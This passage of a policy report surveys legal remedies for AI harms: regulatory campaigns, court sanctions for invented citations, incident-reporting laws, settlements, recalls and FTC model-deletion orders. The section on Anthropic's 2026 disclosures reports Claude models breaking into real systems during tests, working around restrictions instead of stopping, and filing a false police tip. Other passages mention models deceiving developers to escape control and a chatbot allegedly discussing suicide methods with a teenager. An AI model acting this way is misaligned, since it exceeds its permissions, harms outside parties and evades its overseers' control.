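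The Garante also ordered a second campaign, this time for six months, and again required approval of the contents. The order was the first use of a new power, according to the press release by Garante Privacy (2024). The campaign was to explain how ChatGPT works, how OpenAI collects data about users and non-users, and how people could object or have their data deleted. Within 60 days of the campaign's end, OpenAI would have to report how it had responded to people who exercised these rights. This was useful because advertising the right to deletion achieves little if the company ignores the requests.

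OpenAI never had to run the campaign. Its court challenge automatically suspended the campaign order, but to suspend the fine it had to provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base on 15 February 2024, after the Garante opened its case but before it reached a decision. The judge held that the Irish regulator was responsible for the case from that date. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were already complete. The judge found no legal basis for treating those violations differently and noted that other national authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Dublin.

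The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law or whether the campaign was reasonable. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) describes the result as a procedural defeat with the practical effect of a defeat on the merits. The Garante had already removed the decision from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

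Courts have a good reason to delay publicity during an appeal, since nobody can make the public forget an accusation that turns out to be wrong. But delaying publicity does more harm than delaying damages, which can earn interest in the meantime. An Italian who would have objected to the use of her data in 2023 gains little from an advertisement that appears after several newer models have been released.

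### Notices to the people affected

American judges have used individual notices against lawyers who relied on chatbots. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a passenger suing an airline over a knee injury cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies, they filed texts that ChatGPT had also generated, some of which bore the names of real judges.

Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also gave them 14 days to write to their client and to every judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. Each letter had to enclose his ruling and a transcript of the hearing, and each judge's letter also had to include the fake opinion attributed to that judge. The lawyers had to file copies of the letters with the court, which made compliance easy to check. Castel did not order an apology, because "a compelled apology is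 not a sincere apology".

*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) went further. A lawyer defending Alabama's former prisons commissioner had added ChatGPT's invented citations to two motions. Judge Anna Manasco thought a fine would be too weak. If fines and public embarrassment worked, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She publicly reprimanded the lawyer and two colleagues who shared responsibility, and removed all three from the case. She also ordered them to give her ruling to their clients, the opposing lawyers and the presiding judges in all their other pending cases. The invented citations had not misled any of these people, but they were relying on the same lawyers. Having to give the ruling to every client was presumably also a punishment.

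The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of rulings around the world that found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had passed 500 entries by November 2025 and was growing by several a day, a pace that would put it well above a thousand by the end of 2026. The database counts rulings, so it leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed. Many more lawyers were using AI by then, and their opponents had learned to check citations, so the growth does not prove that publicity fails to deter.

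These orders applied to the lawyers who had used ChatGPT, not to OpenAI. The FTC has imposed notice duties on companies that sell or operate AI systems. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. Those subscribers got the warning only after they had paid for the service and perhaps relied on it. If Rite Aid returns to facial recognition after its ban, its order requires it to tell customers when it adds them to a database and when it takes action against them because of a match. A shopper whom staff followed around the store would then learn the reason in time to dispute it.

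### Reports to regulators

Incident-reporting laws require companies to tell the authorities about certain harms even if no one complains. Examples include the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | "Serious incident" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Nothing automatically |
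| AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incident" | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically |
| SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour warning, a suitable authority such as the police | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |

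Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment. Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights also count. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and police work, so a wrongful arrest like that of Angela Lipps might qualify if it happened in Europe. The provider must report the incident once it has established that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and it may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has informed the authorities.

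An EU amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty for general-purpose models already applies, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

SB 53's reporting requirement is much narrower. It covers loss of control of a model, or tampering with or theft of its weights, only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk". This means a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

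The Tumbler Ridge shooting would probably not have counted under SB 53, because OpenAI had not lost control of ChatGPT and the death toll was far below the law's threshold. False arrests and defamatory answers also fall far below it. The law may help California prepare for a disaster, but it does very little about the kinds of injury people have sued over so far.

Neither law gives the injured person a copy of the report. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, and its annual summary will combine incidents without naming anyone. Confidentiality is meant to encourage fuller reports, since a company that expects its report to become evidence will write as little as possible, just as it avoids a full apology. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a company reported late, left out the cause or failed to report at all. A regulator that received enough honest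 reports could still publish the lessons without identifying the companies. However, there are only a few frontier developers, so readers may well guess which one a summary describes.

### Anthropic's disclosures in 2026

Companies can also disclose incidents that no law requires them to report. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

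In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It attributed the incidents only partly to the configuration error. The company found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. British government testers had separately reported a further case.

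On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions Claude had taken on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

One of those actions was a false tip that a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted in July to a Philadelphia police site for information about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did not send detectives after anybody. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to coverage that October by Fortune and The Business Times.

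Their complaint combines slow noticing and slow reporting, which need different solutions. A legal deadline can speed up reporting once a company has noticed an incident. But the deadlines in the AI Act and SB 53 start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so they would not have made Anthropic notice the tip any sooner. Noticing sooner takes better monitoring of what the models do, or an easy way for outsiders such as the police to report odd messages to the developer.

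Based on the published facts, SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic to report any of this, because nobody was hurt and the company found no deception aimed at escaping its control. The public learned about it because Anthropic chose to disclose it, and Anthropic also decided when to publish, how to group the incidents and what to call minimal. The Philadelphia police evidently saw the matter differently.

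Meta and Google also confirmed in 2026 that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Voluntary disclosure makes companies hard to compare, because a developer that searches its logs thoroughly and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that doesn't search. If customers and journalists treat the longer list as proof of a worse product, companies will have a reason to stop searching.

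### Measured effects of disclosure

The best evidence on whether disclosure reduces harm comes from data breaches. In 2003, American states began to require companies to notify people whose data had leaked, with different states passing their laws in different years. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used these differences in timing to estimate the laws' effect on identity-theft reports made to the FTC between 2002 and 2009. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

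That is a modest but worthwhile gain from what is mostly a duty to send letters. People who receive a letter can watch their accounts or freeze their credit, and companies may protect data better to avoid having to send them. The estimate does not separate these two effects. It also relies on victims' complaints, and many victims never complain or never find out how the thief got their details.

Notices about AI will help most when the recipient can act on them. A client who learns that her lawyer cited invented cases can find another lawyer, and a job applicant can ask a person to review a rejection. Someone who learns that a developer trained a model on her old blog posts has fewer options, unless the notice includes a working way to object.

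The other evidence concerns the fear that disclosure invites lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began explaining medical errors to patients, apologising, and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared claims before and after the change.

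| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The monthly rate of total liability costs fell by about 59%. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan towards the end of the period, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. A later study by Kachalia and colleagues (2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programmes with hospitals that did not. Claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, most other outcomes did not change significantly, and none of the hospitals did worse.

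Together, these studies make it fairly unlikely that honest disclosure ruins a hospital, but they are weaker evidence that it saves money. Their results also look better than those for apology laws, under which some doctors faced more lawsuits. The most likely reason is that the hospitals investigated, explained and offered to pay, which is much more than permitting an apology.

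## Changes to the product: injunctions, settlements and recalls

An apology, a correction or a notice can leave the faulty system running as before. To prevent further injuries, the developer has to change the product by adding a safeguard, limiting who may use it, changing the software's objective, giving up one use, or withdrawing it from service. The change also needs a standard for success and someone to check whether it has been met.

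| Change | Example | Who defines success | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added safeguard | Anthropic's filters for song lyrics | Anthropic and the music publishers, without a number | The publishers, by testing |
| Limit on users | Character.AI's rules for under-18s | The company | The company |
| Changed objective | Meta's delivery of housing advertisements | Meta and the US Justice Department, in percentages | Meta, with a reviewer checking the calculation |
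| Ban on a use | SafeRent's scores for tenants with housing vouchers | The two sides in a settlement | Landlords and the company |
| Withdrawal or recall | Waymo's driverless cars | The manufacturer, subject to a regulator | The manufacturer, the regulator and sometimes outsiders |

### Song lyrics in *Concord v. Anthropic*

Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023, alleging that it had trained its Claude models on their lyrics without permission and that Claude reproduced the lyrics for users. They asked for a preliminary injunction covering both Claude's answers and the training of future models.

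The publishers and Anthropic reached an agreement about lyrics in the model's answers, and Judge Eumi Lee approved it in January 2025. Anthropic promised to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics and to apply similar ones to new models. It may change the safeguards as long as they do not become materially less effective. If a model still reproduces lyrics, the publishers can write to Anthropic, which must investigate and either explain how it will fix the problem or state that it will not.

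The agreement sets no maximum error rate, so the two sides could easily disagree about whether a filter has become weaker. But the publishers can test the filter by asking Claude for lyrics, without access to the model's weights.

In March 2025 Lee refused the other half of the request, an order against training on the lyrics. The publishers had sued over 500 songs but wanted the order to cover their whole catalogues, which might include hundreds of thousands of songs and would change as they bought and sold rights. Anthropic would have had trouble knowing which lyrics to avoid. Lee also found that the publishers had not shown harm that money could not repair, since a court can award lost licence fees later. Nobody had yet decided whether training on lyrics was lawful.

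Under American procedure, an injunction must describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, because a company that disobeys it can be punished for contempt of court. A developer filtering billions of documents for lyrics will miss some, since lyrics appear in reviews, novels and fan sites as well as on lyrics pages. A judge would then have to decide whether one missed chorus was disobedience or an ordinary engineering error. If the order came early in the case, the developer might also retrain a model at great expense and then win the case. The Munich court in *GEMA v. Suno* had an easier task, because it was ruling on six named songs and had already found infringement.

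### Chatbots and minors

Families who sue chatbot companies have made their requests much more specific. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Besides damages, they asked the court to order several changes, including

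- age verification for all users;
- parental consent and parental controls for minors;
- an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm;
- reports to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts;
- warnings about psychological dependency;
- quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

An outsider with a test account could check several of these. The reports to parents are harder to check, because a monitor would have to find out how many children the system missed.

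OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the suit. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off some features. OpenAI may alert the parent if it detects signs of serious distress. But the teenager has to accept the link and can later remove it. In early 2026 OpenAI also began using software that estimates users' ages and applies stricter settings to those it judges to be under 18. These measures cover part of the Raines' list, but they lack the independent monitor the family wanted, and OpenAI alone chose how many missed children and false alarms to tolerate.

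Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with one of its chatbots. The company first added safeguards, including a separate model for teenagers and messages directing users to a crisis line. In November 2025 it stopped offering open-ended conversations, its main product, to under-18s. This is a much simpler rule than "respond safely to a distressed child", but it works only if the company can tell which users are children.

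In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, as did Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. The parties did not disclose the terms, so other parents cannot tell whether Character.AI has to keep its age limit.

State governments have more bargaining power than a single family. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports their allegation that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide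 rules.

State consumer-protection laws generally allow attorneys general to seek penalties and an injunction. An order to make ChatGPT "safe for children" would be as vague as the one Lee refused, so the states will need something closer to the Raines' list. Deception claims are also a limited route to redesign, because the easiest way for a company to stop misleading parents about safety is to stop calling the product safe.

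A settlement might require more than a judge would order. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to end claims by more than 50 states and other jurisdictions over young people's use of its social networks. *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company must also cap teenagers' daily use at two hours and hide like counts from under-18s by default. Meta has six months to comply. The terms become stricter if its rivals sign up, so it has less reason to fear losing teenagers to them.

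Regulators can easily check compliance with a two-hour cap, but this measures time rather than harm. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Greene (2026) argues in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens* that the deal is bad for all users, especially the teenagers it is meant to help. Any rule for minors alone also affects adults, because the company has to tell the two groups apart.

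### Meta's housing advertisements

An earlier settlement with Meta is an unusually detailed example of a government negotiating a change to an algorithm. In June 2022, the Justice Department sued the company for housing discrimination under the Fair Housing Act and filed the settlement at the same time. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum.

The case concerned who saw advertisements for homes and mortgages. An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, but Meta decides which members of that audience see the advertisement. Each time a space opens on someone's screen, Meta runs an automatic auction and scores each competing advertisement by

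total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is a prediction of how likely a person is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. If the software predicts more clicks from white users, an advertisement for a flat may go mostly to them even though the landlord never asked for that.

One part of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop using its Special Ad Audience tool for housing advertisements. The tool found people who resembled an advertiser's existing audience, such as its customers. Meta had created it by modifying an older tool after a 2019 settlement with fair-housing groups, but outside researchers found that the new version still produced biased audiences. The 2022 settlement therefore banned this use instead of ordering another repair.

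Meta also had to build a Variance Reduction System to narrow the gap between the people who could have seen an advertisement and those who did. The system checks the audience while the advertisement is running and raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users to bring the audience closer to the intended mix. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surname and postcode.

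The gap, or variance, is

½ × Σ |Eᵍ − Dᵍ|

Eᵍ is group g's share of the eligible audience, weighted by how many advertisements of any kind each person saw in the past 30 days. Dᵍ is the group's share of this advertisement's displays. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but 60% of the displays go to women, the variance is 10%. Meta would have to move 10% of all the displays from women to men to close the gap.

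The settlement did not specify how small the gap had to be. The two sides had until December 2022 to agree on targets, or the deal would lapse. They announced the targets in January 2023, and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) lists them with the first results. The figures below are the shares of housing advertisements, among those displayed at least 300 times, that had to meet each limit.

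| Largest gap allowed | Target, April 2023 | Result, April 2023 | Target from December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% |
| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% |

Meta passed every test, although none of its first results would have met the final targets. Even the final targets allow a racial gap of more than 10% in about a fifth of housing advertisements.

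Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checked the results, was only partly independent. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the variance from totals for each advertisement, without data on individual users. Its results matched Meta's exactly, which rules out an arithmetic mistake but doesn't establish that the totals were correct.

Guidehouse tested the method on invented users. Meta counts a person as belonging to a racial group if the estimated probability is above 50%. At that threshold, and without the random noise that Meta adds for privacy, 96% of the invented advertisements had a gap of 10% or less, compared with only 59.5% at a threshold of 60%. Guidehouse considered 50% reasonable and in line with normal practice, and real advertisements might be less sensitive to the threshold. Still, the choice of threshold, which few people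 would notice, can matter more than several percentage points in a negotiated target.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the first fully independent test, reported in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They bought pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one of each pair as housing to switch the system on. None was actually for housing, because Meta rejects housing advertisements without the label. Some were for products such as golf and hair care, whose audiences they expected to be skewed, and others were for education, insurance and finance. Each advertisement ran for a day on a budget of $20.

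The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 tests for race, the gap exceeded 10% without the system and fell below 10% with it. However, the researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the advertisements with the system on. This probably makes the improvement look somewhat more clear-cut than it was.

But across 36 pairs of advertisements, those run with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six tests of the hair-care advertisement, both of the groups compared saw it less, so Meta had narrowed the gap partly by showing the advertisement to fewer people. When the researchers instead divided the same budget equally among four groups by race and sex, they generally reached more people in every group, so a fairer result did not require a smaller audience.

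Imana and colleagues trace part of the problem to the wording of the targets. The settlement counts displays instead of people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. It also gives every advertisement the same weight, however many people see it. In a sample of political advertisements, leaving out the largest 19% would exempt 79% of all displays. The reviewer's test would not have detected it if Meta had left out its largest housing advertisements, though Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta did this.

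The same experiments compared housing advertisements, for which Meta was ordered to change its system, with job and credit advertisements, to which it had extended the change voluntarily. When the researchers labelled the hair-care advertisement as housing, 43–44% of its displays went to Black users. When they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, the figure was 55–60%, not far below the 60–65% without the system. This suggests that the voluntary version was much weaker, although the researchers tested only one advertisement on three audiences.

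Meta may no longer be running the system. The obligation ended on 27 June 2026, the date given in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, and neither side seems to have said publicly what happened next. The department's case page lists five reviewer's reports, the last revised in December 2024. About five more should have followed. The department last updated the page in January 2025, so Guidehouse may have written reports that never appeared there.

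### Bans on a use

A ban avoids some of these arguments about measurement. SafeRent sells landlords a score for each prospective tenant. Massachusetts applicants with housing vouchers, which pay part of the rent from public funds, sued the company. They alleged that counting credit history and unrelated debts unfairly lowered the scores of voucher holders and of Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent argued that landlords made the final decision, according to Fortune (2024), but the judge let the case continue.

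The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* records that SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.175 million for the applicants, under a settlement approved in November 2024. The company also agreed that for five years it would not give landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for voucher holders. Only people rejected in Massachusetts could claim money, but the ban applies nationwide, according to the applicants' law firm, Cohen Milstein. The product change therefore protects many people who had no part in the lawsuit.

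SafeRent would not be scoring these applicants, so the two sides could postpone agreeing on a fair formula. If SafeRent wants to use a new score after the five years, an independent organisation acceptable to the applicants' side must validate it first. That gives the people affected more say in choosing the reviewer than the Justice Department obtained from Meta.

Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that the ban depends on landlords, who must certify that an applicant has no voucher before SafeRent supplies a score. A landlord who certifies falsely may still get a score, and a landlord without one can still reject a voucher holder based on their credit record. The number of scores SafeRent withholds would not show whether more voucher holders found homes.

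Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams restricts how police use facial recognition but does not change the software. Officers may not arrest someone based on a match, or on a match followed by a line-up, without other reliable evidence. A witness who chooses the same face in a line-up adds little, because the software picks out people who resemble the suspect. The rules, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), also require two examiners and a supervisor to approve each match. A report must list anything about the photograph that makes the match less reliable, and prosecutors receive it if charges follow. Officers who break the rules can lose their jobs.

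Until June 2028 the department may not weaken these protections, and Williams can ask the judge to enforce them. The review of older cases is less independent because the department's civil rights division carries it out. The settlement does not require anyone to tell the people arrested what the review finds.

Detroit police used facial recognition 28 times in 2024, according to Deadline Detroit, and nine times in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The department attributes the drop to policy changes it made in August 2024, BridgeDetroit reported, although the decline had begun before then. Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a false match, but the number of searches is only an indirect measure of wrongful arrests.

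Rite Aid's five-year ban is even easier to check because any use of facial recognition for security or surveillance breaches it.

### Recalls

In all of these cases, the two sides negotiated the terms or the company set them alone. American car-safety law instead has a standing procedure. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, within five working days. It must describe the defect, the vehicles affected and the planned repair, and then report on its progress. NHTSA can investigate whether the repair is adequate, order a recall if the manufacturer refuses one, and impose fines.

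For Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, a recall usually means a software update. In 2025 some of its cars drove past stopped school buses while children might have been crossing. The federal regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall of about 3,000 vehicles in December. But the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, reported more violations after the update, which gave NHTSA evidence from outside the company that the update had not solved the problem.

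Waymo issued two further recalls on the same day in November 2026, and one still had no fix at the end of that month, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The law requires a manufacturer to disclose a defect even if it doesn't yet know how to repair it. Disclosure pressures the company to find a repair, but passengers may be exposed to the defect until then unless someone also restricts the cars.

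California had already imposed such a restriction on 11 November, for a different problem. It barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept operating on city streets, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). California could act quickly because Waymo needs the state's permission to operate, and the state did not have to specify how the software should recognise a closed road.

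No American agency supervises repairs to chatbots in this way. The EU's AI Act lets national authorities demand that a company correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous high-risk system, but the main duties for such systems do not apply until December 2027. A recall procedure for chatbots would also need a better measure of success than the number of copies updated. Waymo can install new software on every car in its fleet, but it took cameras on Austin's school buses to show that the cars were still failing to stop for the buses.

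## Orders to delete data and models

A deletion order makes a company give up its software permanently, whereas Waymo repairs and keeps its software when it recalls its cars. Regulators have mostly used deletion orders against companies that built a model from data they had no right to use. If such a company has to delete only the data, it keeps the model, which is often the reason it wanted the data.

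These orders are based on disgorgement, a legal remedy much older than AI that stops people from keeping the gains of a wrong. For example, a trustee who makes a secret profit from trust property has to pay it to the beneficiaries, even if they lost nothing. When the gain is a model trained on a million people's photographs, the regulator makes the company destroy the model's weights, because those people could not do much with a share of them.

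The FTC was slow to apply this idea to technology companies. In 2019 it let Google and YouTube keep algorithms they had improved with illegally obtained data about children, and it let Facebook keep its facial recognition technology. Google and Facebook both paid large penalties. Rohit Chopra was one of the commissioners who voted against those settlements. In a later case, a much smaller company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", and Chopra called this an important course correction (Chopra 2021, *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*).

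### From photographs to "affected work product"

That smaller company was Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever and sold facial recognition to businesses under the name Paravision. According to the FTC, it told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their photographs unless they turned the feature on. It then turned the feature on for everyone outside three American states and the European Union, and these users could not turn it off. It also promised to delete the photographs of people who closed their accounts, but kept them.

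The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* deals separately with three things that Everalbum had made or kept:

- the photographs and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts, which it had to delete within 30 days;
- "face embeddings", the lists of numbers that software computes from a face in order to compare it with others, which it had to delete within 90 days unless the user expressly agreed to them;
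- "affected work product", also within 90 days.

The order defines affected work product as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from users of the Ever app. Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that another law required it to preserve, such as evidence for a lawsuit, but had to say what it was keeping and why.

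The words "in whole or in part" in this definition set no minimum, so a model trained on ten million photographs is affected work product even if only one of them came from an Ever user. The definition also depends on how the company made the model, not on what its weights contain. The FTC therefore did not have to decide whether a model contains its training data. European regulators have disagreed on that question, as have courts in Munich and London.

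Everalbum could keep the embeddings of users who consented within the 90 days, but consent did not exempt models from deletion, because the definition of affected work product makes no exception for photographs whose owners agreed. Later orders were narrower on this point. The definition in *United States v. Edmodo, LLC*, for example, covers only models developed with children's data for which the company had no valid consent from a parent or authorisation from a school.

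The wording is less clear about models trained on another model's output. Suppose a company uses a model trained on Ever users' photos to label a new set of lawfully bought photographs, deletes that model, and trains a second one on the labelled photographs. The second model has never processed an Ever user's face, but its labels came from a model that had. An order against Cambridge Analytica, discussed below, covers anything that "originated" from the data, which might cover the second model more easily than Everalbum's "developed using". No court seems to have had to decide whether such orders cover a model like this, because the companies have settled or failed to defend themselves.

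### The FTC's cases from 2019 to 2024

The remedy dates to the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, according to Jotwell, a site where law professors review one another's work. The British political consultancy used a Facebook app that falsely told users it would not collect identifying information. Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019) reports that 250,000 to 270,000 people used the app. Through them, the company also obtained data about 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends. It used the data to profile voters and target advertisements.

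The FTC's *Final Order* gave Cambridge Analytica ten days to destroy the data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", derived even in part from the data. The company also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data, and it could never again benefit from the data or the work product. According to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*, the company had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the complaint. The first deletion order therefore applied to a business that no longer had customers.

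The FTC then used the remedy in a series of settlements.

| Company | Alleged wrong | What had to go | What else the order imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Collecting Facebook data by deception | The data, and any algorithms or equations from them | A list of everyone who had received the data; a ban on benefiting from them |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Applying face recognition without consent; keeping photographs it had promised to delete | Photographs, face embeddings, models | Express consent before any future use of users' faces for recognition; no payment |
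| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' permission | The data, unless parents later agreed; models | $1.5 million; a limit on how long they could keep children's data |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Collecting pupils' data without valid consent and using them for advertising | Models built with the data | A $6 million penalty, suspended; limits on collecting pupils' data |
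| Ring, 2023 | Letting staff view customers' private videos; poor security | Videos that staff had reviewed and annotated for research; models built from that work | $5.8 million; a 20-year privacy and security programme |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Using face recognition in shops without proper testing or training | Customers' images; models built from them, including those held by others | A five-year ban on face recognition; notices to customers if it resumed |
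| X-Mode and InMarket, January 2024 | Selling or using phone location data without proper consent | Location data and products made from them, with exceptions for consent and anonymised data | Bans on selling certain location data |
| Avast, February 2024 | Selling browsing histories after promising to protect users from tracking | Data passed to its subsidiary Jumpshot; products and algorithms from them | $16.5 million; a ban on selling browsing data for advertising; notices to users |
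| Gravy Analytics, December 2024 | Selling location data without checking that people had consented | Past location data and products made from them | Limits on using data about visits to sensitive places |

WW, formerly Weight Watchers, owned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. Children could sign up by saying they were at least 13, and the FTC found that hundreds of them later changed their birth dates to show they were younger. They kept their access until FTC staff contacted the companies. The settlement required WW and Kurbo to destroy any model developed with the children's data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that the FTC had not accused the companies of training a model on the data, and nobody had identified such a model.

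Edmodo, which ran online classrooms, told schools that they alone were responsible for complying with children's privacy law. It then used pupils' data to show advertisements, a non-educational purpose that schools could not approve on parents' behalf. By the time of the settlement, Edmodo had left the American market. The FTC suspended the whole penalty because the company could not pay, but Edmodo still had to delete models.

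The FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home security camera company, of exposing customers to spying and harassment. The deletion clause in the FTC's order was closely tied to the conduct at issue. It covers the recordings that Ring's staff and contractors had reviewed and annotated for research, and the models developed from that review, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against Home Security Camera Company Ring*. It did not affect models that Ring had built in other ways. In a case announced the same day, over children's voice recordings made by its Alexa assistant, Amazon had to delete data and pay $25 million.

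The 2024 cases concerned data brokers and an antivirus company, whose products were often more like lists than trained models. InMarket, for instance, grouped phone owners for advertisers by where they went. A company that lists people who visit a particular kind of church still gains from their location data, so the orders refer to products as well as algorithms. Deleting such a list also helps each person on it more than deleting a face-recognition model helps any one person whose photograph was used to train it, because an advertiser can use the list to find the people on it.

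Few if any companies in this series seem to have been seriously hurt by losing a model. One was bankrupt, another had left the country, and WW may have had no model to delete. Everalbum closed its photo app in September 2020, four months before the FTC announced the case. In its 2022 compliance report, the company, by then renamed Paravision, stated that none of the technology it was selling had been trained on data from the app's users. It was using public datasets, photographs of its own employees and pictures bought abroad, and it described its technology as one of the highest ranked in the world. So either the company had replaced the affected models before the report or it had never sold them. Google and Facebook had kept their models, which were worth far more.

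### Unlawful data and harmful use

The FTC's main complaint against Rite Aid was about how it used facial recognition. According to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, the company had failed to test the technology's accuracy, ensure that pictures were good enough, or train its staff properly. It had also ignored the risk that errors would affect customers of some races or one sex more than others. Staff then followed or accused innocent people because of false matches.

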